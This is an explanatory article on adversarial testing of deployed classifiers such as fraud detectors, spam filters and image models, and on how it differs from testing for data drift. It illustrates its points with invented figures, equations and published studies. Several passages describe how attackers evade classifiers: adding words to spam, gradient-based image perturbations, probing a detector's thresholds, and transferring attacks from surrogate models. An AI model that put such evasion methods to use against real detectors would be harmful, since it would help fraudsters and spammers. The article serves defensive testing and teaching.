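# Testing Deployed Machine Learning Models with Adversarial Agents, and How It Differs from Testing for Data Drift

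## What a deployed model's accuracy figure measures

Adversarial testing of a machine learning model means attacking it, within agreed limits, to learn how it fails when someone is trying to make it fail. Organisations have reason to do this wherever an opponent gains from a wrong answer, as with spam filters, malware scanners, face recognition at login, and systems that screen card payments for fraud. In more elaborate tests, the tester builds an adversarial agent, a program that tries a series of inputs on the target model (the deployed model under test) and often learns from the responses.

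Apart from any adversarial testing, operators measure a deployed model's accuracy and monitor for drift, a change over time in the data the model receives. Neither check needs an adversary, and a model can do well on both even when a patient fraudster can get past it whenever they like.

### Training data, test data and the assumption that joins them

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, and each of its examples pairs an input with the correct answer, called a label. The input might be a payment's amount, time, merchant and country, and the label "fraud" or "honest". During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels on the training data. The developers keep back other labelled examples, the test data, and count how often the model gets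 those right. This testing usually happens before deployment, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Once deployed, the model meets new inputs without labels.

The count on the test data is an estimate from a sample. Let P stand for the distribution from which inputs x and their labels y come, and f for the model. The estimate and the quantity it stands for are then

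$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i] \;\approx\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[f(x)=y]$$

where the left side is the share of correct answers on n test examples. With enough independent draws from P the two sides come close together. But the right side describes next month's performance only if next month's inputs also come from P. This is the same-distribution assumption, and a larger test set does nothing to check it, because every example in the set predates the inputs in question.

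In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) observed that essentially all data mining methods assume that the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. A spammer who rewrites his messages because a filter blocked the last batch violates that assumption.

### A fraud detector in figures

The running example is an invented fraud detector that receives 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and flags 1% of the honest ones.

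| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Honest | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs that no adversary has influenced. An adversary, or attacker, is a person or program that chooses inputs to make the model err. The inputs in the table are clean because the fraudsters are not adapting to the detector. The detector correctly flagged 4,500 frauds and passed 985,050 honest payments, which makes 989,550 correct answers and a clean accuracy of 98.955%.

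A program that flags nothing would be right about all 995,000 honest payments and wrong about every fraud, giving it an accuracy of 99.5%. That is more than half a percentage point higher than the detector's accuracy, because honest payments outnumber frauds by 199 to one. The share of fraud in this example is invented but not extreme, as *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts fraud at generally below 1% of transactions.

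Two other figures distinguish the detector from the program that flags nothing, for which both are zero. Recall is the share of frauds that the model catches, here 4,500 of 5,000, or 90%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9,950 of 995,000, or 1%. Because harmless cases far outnumber frauds, even a 1% false alarm rate means that only about 31% of the month's 14,450 alerts concern real frauds.

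The trade-off between the two kinds of error is a business decision that no accuracy figure settles. In their spam experiments, Dalvi and colleagues tried three settings, which treated losing a legitimate message as 10, 100 or 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam message through. A bank would probably weigh the two errors differently because, according to the 2020 survey, a single missed fraud can cost a cardholder the whole balance.

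Because fraud is rare, recall is also harder to estimate precisely than accuracy. A test set of 100,000 payments with the same share of fraud contains only 500 frauds. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.06 percentage points for accuracy and ±2.6 points for recall. These margins account only for sampling error, and they also depend on the same-distribution assumption.

### Measuring the same figures in production

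After release, the operator would like to fill in the same table every month with real payments. The two column totals are easy to get because the system logs what it flagged. The rows need labels, which arrive late in fraud work. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the delay in a real card-fraud system. Its operator had blocked only 1% of the compromised cards within an hour of their first fraud and 30% within a day. A large majority were blocked within a week or ten days, and some frauds were discovered only when cardholders reported them, sometimes weeks later.

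Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period, and notes that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before evaluating a fraud model. A monthly accuracy figure therefore often measures how the model performed months earlier.

Labels also cover only some payments. Investigators have time for a limited number of alerts, and *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) describes a first phase in which those alerts supply all the labels. Payments that raised no alert stay unlabelled unless a customer complains, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that customers differ in how carefully they read their statements.

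Suppose investigators review all 14,450 of the invented detector's alerts and no other payments. They find 4,500 frauds, and recall computed from the reviewed cases is 100%. Any detector that flagged at least one fraud would get the same result, because the missed frauds are all among the payments that nobody reviewed. If customers later report 300 of the 500 missed frauds, measured recall drops to 93.75%, still above the true 90%.

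One remedy is to review some passed payments at random. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, bases a decision procedure on such audits, in which every payment has a known chance of selection, so that the reviewed cases represent the rest. But these audits are labour-intensive. In the invented example, about one passed payment in 2,000 is a fraud, so an audit of 10,000 would find around five, too few for a firm estimate. In Deng's experiments, which simulated audits on three public datasets, sparse auditing delayed the point at which a bank could safely let the model act alone, while intensive auditing eventually took up the analysts' time that automation was meant to save.

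Audits do not remove the delay in labels. Deng proves a result that bears on every production metric: without some assumption about how the missing labels relate to the old ones, a bank cannot calculate from its records the model's current error rate on recent approved payments whose labels are outstanding. The records contain everything the bank knows today, including the payments, the model's scores, the audit selections and all labels that have arrived. The same records are consistent with all of those unlabelled payments being honest, which would make the error rate on them zero, or all of them being fraudulent, which would make it 100%. The bank would make the same decision in either case because its records would be identical.

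Deng assumes a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. The current rate may exceed the average rate behind the audited cases by at most L times the average age of their labels, where L is a rate of change that the bank fixes in advance. If L is 0.01 of a percentage point a month and the audited labels are two months old on average, the bank adds 0.02 of a point to its estimate. This is a weaker form of the same-distribution assumption, and a bank can use its own history to justify it for slow changes in shopping habits. It is much harder to justify for an adversary, because a fraudster who finds a gap this week can raise the error rate faster than any L that the bank took from quieter years.

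### Three causes of a wrong answer

Some errors occur on familiar kinds of input because frauds and honest purchases overlap in the data. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a traveller whose first payment abroad raises an alert, though the next few payments in the same area would have removed the suspicion. The 500 missed frauds and 9,950 false alarms in the invented table are errors of this kind.

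Benign drift is a change over time in the data a model receives that nobody caused in order to defeat the model. For example, customers start using a new payment app or buying groceries online, and a detector trained on last year's payments begins to flag their payments.

The remaining cause is an adversary. A fraudster might make small trial payments, note which ones go through, and keep later payments below the amount that seems to trigger the detector.

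The fraud literature often uses one term for both drift and adversaries. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, use "concept drift" both for customers whose habits evolve and for fraudsters who change their strategies, and *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) uses "dataset shift" for the same two things. Sharing a term causes little trouble when deciding when to retrain, since either change can leave the old model out of date. Testing needs to distinguish them, however, because only the fraudsters' changes depend on the model. Specialists in attacks also separate them from other model failures, and Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy outside the scope of their taxonomy.

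A production metric combines all three. If the hypothetical detector's recall falls from 90% to 80%, it misses another 500 frauds a month, whether the cause is a new app or a new gang. Accuracy falls only from 98.955% to 98.905%, a change few people would notice on a chart.

### From spam filters to altered images

Vassilev and colleagues trace early work on evasion attacks back to 1988. In these attacks, someone deliberately changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. The experiments that led to today's tests began with work on spam.

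In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues attacked a naive Bayes filter, a simple classifier that treats each word in a message as separate evidence for or against spam and adds up the evidence. Their simulated spammer knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to a message, starting with those that counted most strongly as signs of legitimate mail. The test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The attack raised the number of missed spam messages from 94 to all 481, while false alarms stayed at two. The filter's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, slightly below what it would have scored by flagging nothing. A spammer who could only swap words for synonyms still got 408 messages through.

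The same paper roughly simulates benign drift. The researchers trained the filter on the linguistics list, then ran it on a different collection that had conference announcements and job mail instead of linguistics discussions. It performed only marginally worse than a filter trained on that second collection. This is weak evidence that such filters withstand drift in general, because the researchers tested only one swap of datasets and left the differing proportions of spam out of the calculation. Still, this type of filter coped with a change of mailbox but failed against 20 well-chosen words.

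Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that anticipated the word-adding attack. It missed 93 spam messages and flagged no legitimate ones. That result depended on the spammer behaving exactly as their model predicted and on each side knowing the other's costs and payoffs, which the researchers thought unlikely in practice. The following year, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer knows everything and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to defeat it.

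*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded by storing signatures of known spam images and extracting the text from suspicious ones, and spammers then covered the images with random noise. Biggio and Roli call this pattern reactive because each side waits for the other's move, and they recommend that designers simulate attacks before deployment instead. They also warn that a classifier that is more accurate than another in the absence of attack may perform worse than it as attacks get stronger.

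Interest in the subject grew sharply after 2013, when two groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, independently found an efficient way to construct attacks. According to Vassilev and colleagues, both used the model's gradient, which gives the direction to change each part of an input to push the model towards a wrong answer. Szegedy's group found that changes too small for a person to see could alter the answers of deep neural networks that recognise objects in photographs, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) took the results to mean that even classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that make a label correct. The weakness remains after more than a decade of work on defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to explain it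 theoretically.

Attackers outside the laboratory seem to need much less mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. The researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring.

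## How an adversary's inputs differ from drifted data

A blurred phishing page and a payment from a new app both contain something missing from a model's training data, so both violate the assumption that training and deployment data come from the same distribution. They differ in intent, since someone blurred the page to get it past a detector, while the customer used the new app without thinking about the bank's detector.

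### Expected loss under drift and under attack

A loss function, written ℓ, gives each answer a number that is higher for worse answers. In the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer 0, and the average over many inputs is the error rate. For drifted data, the quantity to estimate is the expected loss under a changed distribution:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

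As before, f is the model and x is an input with label y. Q is the current distribution, which has replaced P, and 𝔼 is the average over Q.

For an adversary, the quantity is the expected loss when the worst available input replaces each original one:

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

The average is over the old distribution P, but the model receives x′ instead of x. A(x) is the set of inputs the adversary could submit in place of x, and x′ is the one with the largest loss. For a payment on a stolen card, A(x) might contain every combination of amount, time and merchant that still gets the thief the goods. In image research, it usually contains all images within a small distance ε of the original, as in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025). The label y stays the same because changing these details doesn't make a fraudulent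 payment legitimate.

With 0-or-1 loss, 1 − R_adv is the model's robust accuracy, the share of correct answers when a specified adversary may alter each input. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the adversary may leave x unchanged.

Suppose a thief could carry out the same theft in 1,000 ways and the detector flags 999 of them. If thieves' habits drift until they use all 1,000 equally often, the average loss on these payments is 0.001. A thief who knows which method the detector misses uses it every time, and the loss is 1. A thief who has to find that method by trial and error needs about 500 attempts on average. The maximum in the second formula therefore describes an attacker with perfect knowledge and unlimited tries, and real attackers do less damage. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) makes the same distinction for images,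 between average performance on changes made without regard to the classifier and worst-case performance on changes tailored to it.

The second quantity, R_adv, can also be written in the same form as the first, as the expected loss under the distribution Q_f of inputs that the adversary submits. This distribution depends on the model, so a different model would face a different one. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses this similarity to derive guarantees for any test distribution within a set distance of the original data, whether the change comes from adversarial examples, corruption or some other variation. The guarantees don't hold beyond that distance, and a new payment app could shift the data further.

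### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians classify changes in data by which part of the distribution of inputs X and labels Y has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y|X), the chance of each label given the input, stays the same. Most of the altered test sets for image classifiers are of this type, according to *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), because the pictures come from a new source but a picture of a dog is still labeled "dog". For the fraud detector, covariate shift would mean that customers make more purchases at night, but each kind of night purchase is as likely to be fraudulent as before.

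In label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. If fraud at the invented bank doubled to 10,000 cases a month with no change in method, the detector's recall would stay at 90% and its false alarm rate at 1%. The share of alerts that were real frauds would rise from about 31% to about 48% because fraud would be more common.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, payments from abroad may be a strong sign of fraud until a boom in travel makes them a very weak one.

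The names for these kinds of drift vary between fields. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of malicious Android apps, calls covariate drift "virtual", concept drift "real" and the two together "hybrid". *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

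These categories describe where the distribution changed, but a tester also needs to know why, and none of them identifies an adversary. Suppose the bank processes 100,000 small night-time payments a month, ten of them fraudulent, and fraudsters discover that the detector ignores such payments and move 990 more frauds there. P(X) hardly changes, but the chance that a small night-time payment is fraudulent rises from 0.01% to about 1%, which is concept shift. A data leak would produce the same figures if it brought in 990 thieves who happened to make small purchases at night, without knowing that the detector ignores them.

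### A linear model with 10,000 features

A simple example shows how much the reason can matter. Suppose a model takes an input of 10,000 numbers, called features, multiplies each by a weight of +1 or −1, and adds the results to get a score. It flags the input if the score is above a threshold. Now suppose each feature changes by at most a small amount, e.

If each of the 10,000 features moves up or down by e at random, each changes the score by +e or −e with equal probability, and these changes mostly cancel. Each change has variance e², so the total has variance 10,000e² and a standard deviation of 100e. An adversary who knows the weights lowers every feature with weight +1 and raises every feature with weight −1. Every change then lowers the score, for a total drop of 10,000e.

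For n features the ratio is √n, so it grows with the size of the input. With a million features, the random change has a standard deviation of 1,000e and the adversary's change is 1,000,000e.

If an input's score is 1,000e above the threshold, random changes would have to lower it by ten standard deviations to cross the threshold, which has a probability of roughly one in 10²³. The adversary can cross it by changing each feature by a little over e/10, or by changing about 1,000 features by the full e and leaving the other 9,000 unchanged.

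Drift is seldom random in this sense, however. It often has a consistent direction, and it can then do as much harm as an attack. Inflation, for example, raises nearly all prices together. If every feature rises by e and the model happens to have 4,000 positive weights and 6,000 negative ones, the score falls by 2,000e. That is twenty standard deviations of the random change, and it is enough to bring the input in the example below the threshold.

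But the model's weights did not determine the direction in which prices moved. Prices would have risen just as much if the bank had used a model with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative weights, and that model's score would not have changed. An adversary can move the score by 10,000e for any set of weights, by choosing a new direction for each set. A tester can therefore collect one set of drifted data and try every candidate model on it, but has to run a new attack for each candidate.

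Benign drift won't necessarily hit a model's weak points only by rare accident, because the model learns its weights from the same world that later drifts. For example, it may rely most on merchant categories or devices, and those may be what changes when shopping habits do.

### Would the inputs have changed anyway?

One way to distinguish an adversary's inputs from drifted data is to ask whether the inputs would have changed in the same way if the model had been different. Inflation would have raised payment amounts regardless of the model, but a fraudster who keeps payments just below the amount that triggers the detector would have chosen other amounts if the trigger had been different.

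In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, such as the weights of a linear model. If the choice of model doesn't affect the data, D is the same for every θ at any given date and changes only over time. Perdomo and colleagues study the case where the distribution depends only on the model, so redeploying the same model a year later would produce the same distribution. Gower-Winter and colleagues allow both kinds of change at once. They call changes caused by a model's predictions "performative drift" and all others "intrinsic drift".

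A bank cannot tell from its logs whether its model's answers are influencing the data, because the logs contain only the data that arrived under the model it ran. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose an experiment that divides the range of a feature into blocks, gives all inputs in a block the same answer regardless of the model, and swaps the answers after a fixed period. A statistical test then compares how the density of inputs changed after correct answers and after wrong ones. If the changes differ, the answers are influencing the data.

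In simulated streams of 100,000 inputs, longer periods made such influence easier to detect. When the simulation contained no influence, the method still reported some in 0% to 20% of runs. The researchers consider those rates low for drift detection, but 20% is far above the test's 1% significance level. Using the method on live payments would also mean approving some that look fraudulent, just to see who comes back. Most operators will have to judge whether such influence exists by considering who sends the inputs and what they gain.

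### Hard cases

Suppose spammers replace one blocked word a month. On a chart of the filter's recall, this looks like benign drift, but even at that pace the change is adversarial, because a filter that blocked different words would have led to different replacements. When the same spammers switch from selling watches to selling diet pills, as they would have done under any filter, the change is natural drift. A single stream of spam or malware can contain both kinds of change. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* counts changes in malware families as natural drift, although some malware presumably mutates because detectors caught the previous version.

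Honest people respond to models too. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates with a child's success at school, so a school might use it to select pupils, and parents who learn of this can raise the number with books nobody reads. The paper models this as a game in which one player, Jury, publishes a classifier and the other, Contestant, may then change his input at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so he changes his input only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury scores a point whenever the classifier's answer on the changed input matches the correct answer for the original one.

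Suppose each extra book costs 0.05 and the school wants children from homes that already had at least 50 books. If it sets the bar at 50, any family with at least 11 books will get in, because the 39 books it might need cost only 1.95. If it sets the bar at 89, a family with 50 books buys 39 and gets in, while a family with 49 would have to spend the full 2 and does not bother. The school gets the pupils it wanted, but some deserving families have to buy books. Hardt and colleagues show that for costs of this general type a learning algorithm can get as close as desired to the best possible result, and that for arbitrary costs the problem is computationally intractable. They also tested the idea on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where removing a link to malware costs a spammer revenue. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their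 estimate of the costs was inaccurate.

The parents' inputs depend on the model, so a fixed set of drifted data cannot test for them. The parents want their child accepted, which is the correct answer if the child is a good student, so they are hardly attackers. Hardt and colleagues point out that this is why the game is not zero-sum. Testing for the parents' behaviour still requires searching for the inputs that people would choose, as with an adversary, but the search should be limited to what honest applicants can afford and are willing to do.

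A model can also change the data without anyone choosing inputs to influence it. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that judges a borrower risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. By the definition given earlier, this is benign drift because nobody made the change to defeat the model, even though a different model would have led to different rates and different defaults. Besides applying that definition, a tester therefore needs to ask whether anyone is choosing the inputs with the model's answer in mind.

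A small example from the same paper shows the effect of retraining. An input X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts an outcome with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the strength of the link between X and the outcome without the model, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1. A model trained before deployment has θ = 0.2, but deploying it changes the link in the data to 0.22. Repeated retraining moves θ to 0.22, then 0.222, until it settles near 0.2222. Perdomo and colleagues call this final model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces doesn't change it. It is not the best model available, because a model with θ = 0.25 would have a lower loss on the data that model itself produces.

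Retraining settles like this if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the data. Otherwise it may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that a single stable model may not exist, or may be too hard to compute, though learning methods that guarantee low regret (cumulative loss close to that of the best fixed choice) still achieve a form of stability. An attacker who always uses the gap that is easiest to exploit fits the assumption of small effects poorly, because a minor update that closes one gap can shift the whole attack to another.

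Strategic classification is formally a special case of performative prediction, as Perdomo and colleagues note and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) repeats, but the two approaches start from different information. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that performative prediction assumes a smooth response to the model, while the survey's other frameworks start from what individuals want. Starting from what individuals want is probably more useful for a tester who knows something about the fraudsters' costs.

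The criterion is hardest to apply to an attack aimed at someone else's model. Suppose a gang tunes its payments until they pass one bank's detector, then sends the same payments to a second bank. Taken literally, the criterion classes these payments as benign drift for the second bank, because they would have been the same whatever detector it ran. The linear model shows why this is wrong. If the gang chose the direction of its changes to fit the first bank's weights, and the second bank's weights have the same sign for 7,500 of the 10,000 features, the changes move the second bank's score by 7,500e − 2,500e = 5,000e. This is half the effect of a tailored attack and fifty times the standard deviation of a random change. The attack gains nothing only if the two models' weights have the same sign for half the features or fewer.

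So the question should cover models of the same kind, including any that share training data or methods with the target. The researchers in the Android study attacked their targets this way. They trained a simple classifier as a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and practises on, and used it to alter lists of app features. They then tried the altered lists on seven other types of model.

### The case for a common cause

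*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers distinguish too sharply between failures on adversarial inputs and failures on randomly corrupted ones. Robustness to either depends on the error set E, which contains all the inputs that a model gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted input falls outside E. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean input lies more than a distance ε from the nearest point of E.

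For a linear model, each determines the other. If noise with standard deviation σ in every feature causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures that researchers often use for tests, each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and noise of this strength typically moves an image a distance of 5.54. The nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks, though far from linear, came close to the same relation. On their view nobody should be surprised that small adversarial changes exist, given how often these models fail on noisy images.

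Their training experiments partly fit the theory. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial inputs with their correct labels, also reduced errors under noise and blur, and training on noisy images gave some protection against attack. A group of published defences that later proved worthless had also failed to reduce errors under noise, so a quick noise test would have exposed them. But adversarial training increased errors under fog and changes in contrast. With the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained model was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary model.

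If a model makes errors under random noise, it very likely has adversarial inputs close by, so testers can treat those errors as a warning sign. But the absence of errors under noise does not show that a model has no adversarial inputs nearby. In the linear example with 10,000 features, a million random trials would almost certainly produce no errors, yet an adversary needed only a tenth of the permitted change to cause one. Random noise is also only one kind of benign change, and it does not resemble others, such as the arrival of a new payment app.

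### Whether one kind of robustness brings the other

If the two kinds of failure had a common cause in practice, defences against attack should also help with natural changes in data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, using 204 models trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They distinguished synthetic shifts, which are modifications to existing images and include adversarial changes, from natural shifts, where the images are new and unmodified.

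Better models tend to do better on every test set, so the researchers corrected for accuracy on the standard one. Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard test accuracy achieve there. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, effective robustness had practically no correlation with robustness to adversarial attack (−0.05) and a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions.

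There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models held up better than expected on neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly from each other, with effective robustness averaging 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on two video collections. But adversarial training had lowered their accuracy to begin with, and on average they still did worse on those frames than comparable models trained without it. One adversarially trained model did gain 5.7 points in absolute accuracy on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

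Larger and more varied training data was the only remedy that helped across several natural shifts, and in 2020 it helped little. The best model trained this way lost 7.5 points on the newly collected test set, compared with a normal loss of 8.6. A year later, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that its CLIP models, which learn from images together with text, shrank the accuracy gap under natural shift by up to 75%. The 2020 results are therefore out of date as a measure of how badly models cope with natural shift, but they are still good evidence that resistance to attack did not make models resistant to drift.

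The transfer in the other direction looks no better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 models on ordinary images and on shifted ones, which included both newly collected pictures and artificial corruptions. Two of their CIFAR-10 models show the contrast, with all figures in per cent:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on shifted images |
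|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed for corrupted images | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ResNet18 with adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

CARD-Deck led a public ranking for corrupted images, but an attacker could still defeat it almost every time. The two models in the table differ in architecture as well as training, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the wider data are consistent with it. Among the CIFAR-10 models, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and adversarial robustness on shifted ones, or between adversarial robustness on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones. Under most shifts, however, a model's accuracy on ordinary images predicted its accuracy on shifted ones, and its adversarial robustness on ordinary images predicted its robustness on shifted ones.

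Even so, models were less robust to attack when the data shifted. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18, 20 and 27 percentage points across three groups of models. Li and colleagues estimate from the trend that an ImageNet model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images would reach only 43% on shifted ones. They also found that defences against one type of attack often gave little protection against another. Adversarial training also improved accuracy on noisy images in this study, which gives some support to Ford and colleagues' view.

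More recent work has not settled the matter. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for models that learn from recordings of individual birds and then classify passive soundscape recordings. It also cites earlier studies in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data. The Android study found that models became less robust to attack as the apps moved further in time from the training data, which fits the pattern in images. Whether adversarial training helps with drift seems to depend on the data and the kind of drift. None of these experiments used payments, so passing one test does not give a bank good reason to skip the other.

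### Choosing the test

The table below matches common worries to tests. The middle column shows whether the same change would have happened under a different model.

| Worry | Same change under a different model? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Customers take up a new payment app | Yes | Measure recall and false alarms on labelled payments from the app |
| Fraud becomes more common but uses the same methods | Yes | Recalculate alerts and accuracy for the new share of fraud |
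| Faulty equipment adds noise or drops fields | Yes | Measure errors on randomly corrupted inputs |
| Fraudsters probe the detector and adapt, quickly or slowly | No | Search for the worst input in the allowed set, again for each version of the model |
| A gang reuses payments that passed another bank's detector | Yes for this bank's model, no for detectors of the same kind | Build attacks on a surrogate model and submit them to the target |
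| Honest applicants tailor their forms | No | Simulate the changes that would be worth their cost to an applicant |
| The model's own decisions alter the outcomes | No | Vary the decisions in a controlled experiment |
| Attackers strike after the data have drifted | Yes for the drift, no for the attack | Run the attacks on recent inputs as well as on the original test data |

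## Testing a model against benign drift

To test a model against benign drift, the tester trains it on older data and tests it on newer data, keeping the real proportion of each class in the test data. The tester then replays the later months one at a time and, finally, simulates changes that have not happened yet. After release, when labels arrive late, operators use statistics and estimates that need no labels.

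### Splitting the data by date

The usual way to test a classifier ignores dates. In ten-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles the data, divides them into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used as the test set. A bank that tested its fraud detector this way would train it on payments from December and then test it on payments from November.

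*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates the measured performance of Android malware classifiers, and called the effect temporal bias. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data, which makes its relatives in the test data easy to recognise. In real use, new families keep appearing that have no relatives in the training data.

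To avoid the bias, every training example must predate every test example. Harmless and malicious examples in each test month must also come from the same period. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can score well by learning which operating system functions are new.

Fraud work needs one more precaution because labels arrive late. A detector that goes live on 1 January can be trained only on labels the bank had by 31 December. If labels take 120 days to arrive, the newest payments in the training data date from early September. The tester also has to wait until the labels for the test months are final before scoring the detector. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in December 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle.

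### Keeping the real share of each class

Testers often want to balance a test set because the rare class is the one that interests them. Balancing distorts precision, the share of alerts that are real, and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Pendlebury and colleagues call this distortion spatial bias. The invented fraud detector has a precision of 31% and a recall of 90%, so its F1 is 0.46. Suppose a tester keeps all 5,000 frauds but only 5,000 of the honest payments. The detector still catches 4,500 frauds, but it raises 50 false alarms instead of 9,950. Precision rises to 99% and F1 to 0.94, although the detector hasn't changed.

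Pendlebury and colleagues showed both biases with 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested two published classifiers, Drebin and MamaDroid. In the time-ordered runs, they trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years. They estimate that about 10% of Android apps are malicious, so only the last row of F1 scores below is realistic.

| Split | Malware in training and test data | Drebin | MamaDroid |
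|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| By date | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| By date | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Both classifiers score well in the third row, but a program that flags every app would score about the same. Its F1 would be 0.95 with 90% malware and 0.18 with 10% malware. An unrealistic class ratio can therefore hide nearly all of the decay, even when the dates are in the right order.

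The rule about proportions applies only to the test data. A developer may put extra malware into the training data, which generally raises recall and lowers precision.

### Replaying later months

A single score for two years of test data hides when the model began to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore compute the score separately for each month and summarise the curve with a measure they call area under time. If m₁ to m_N are the values of a metric in N successive months, then

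$$\mathrm{AUT}(m,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{m_k+m_{k+1}}{2}$$

A model that scores 1 every month has an AUT of 1. If the fraud detector's recall over four months is 0.90, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.70, its AUT is (0.88 + 0.83 + 0.75)/3 = 0.82. A detector with recall of 0.90 for three months and 0.42 in the fourth also has an AUT of 0.82, so a tester should look at the monthly values as well.

Over 24 months, the AUT of F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MamaDroid and 0.64 for a deep learning classifier. A buyer comparing the best scores in the original papers would have chosen MamaDroid. Drebin did better than the deep learning classifier in the first few months, which would matter to anyone who retrains often.

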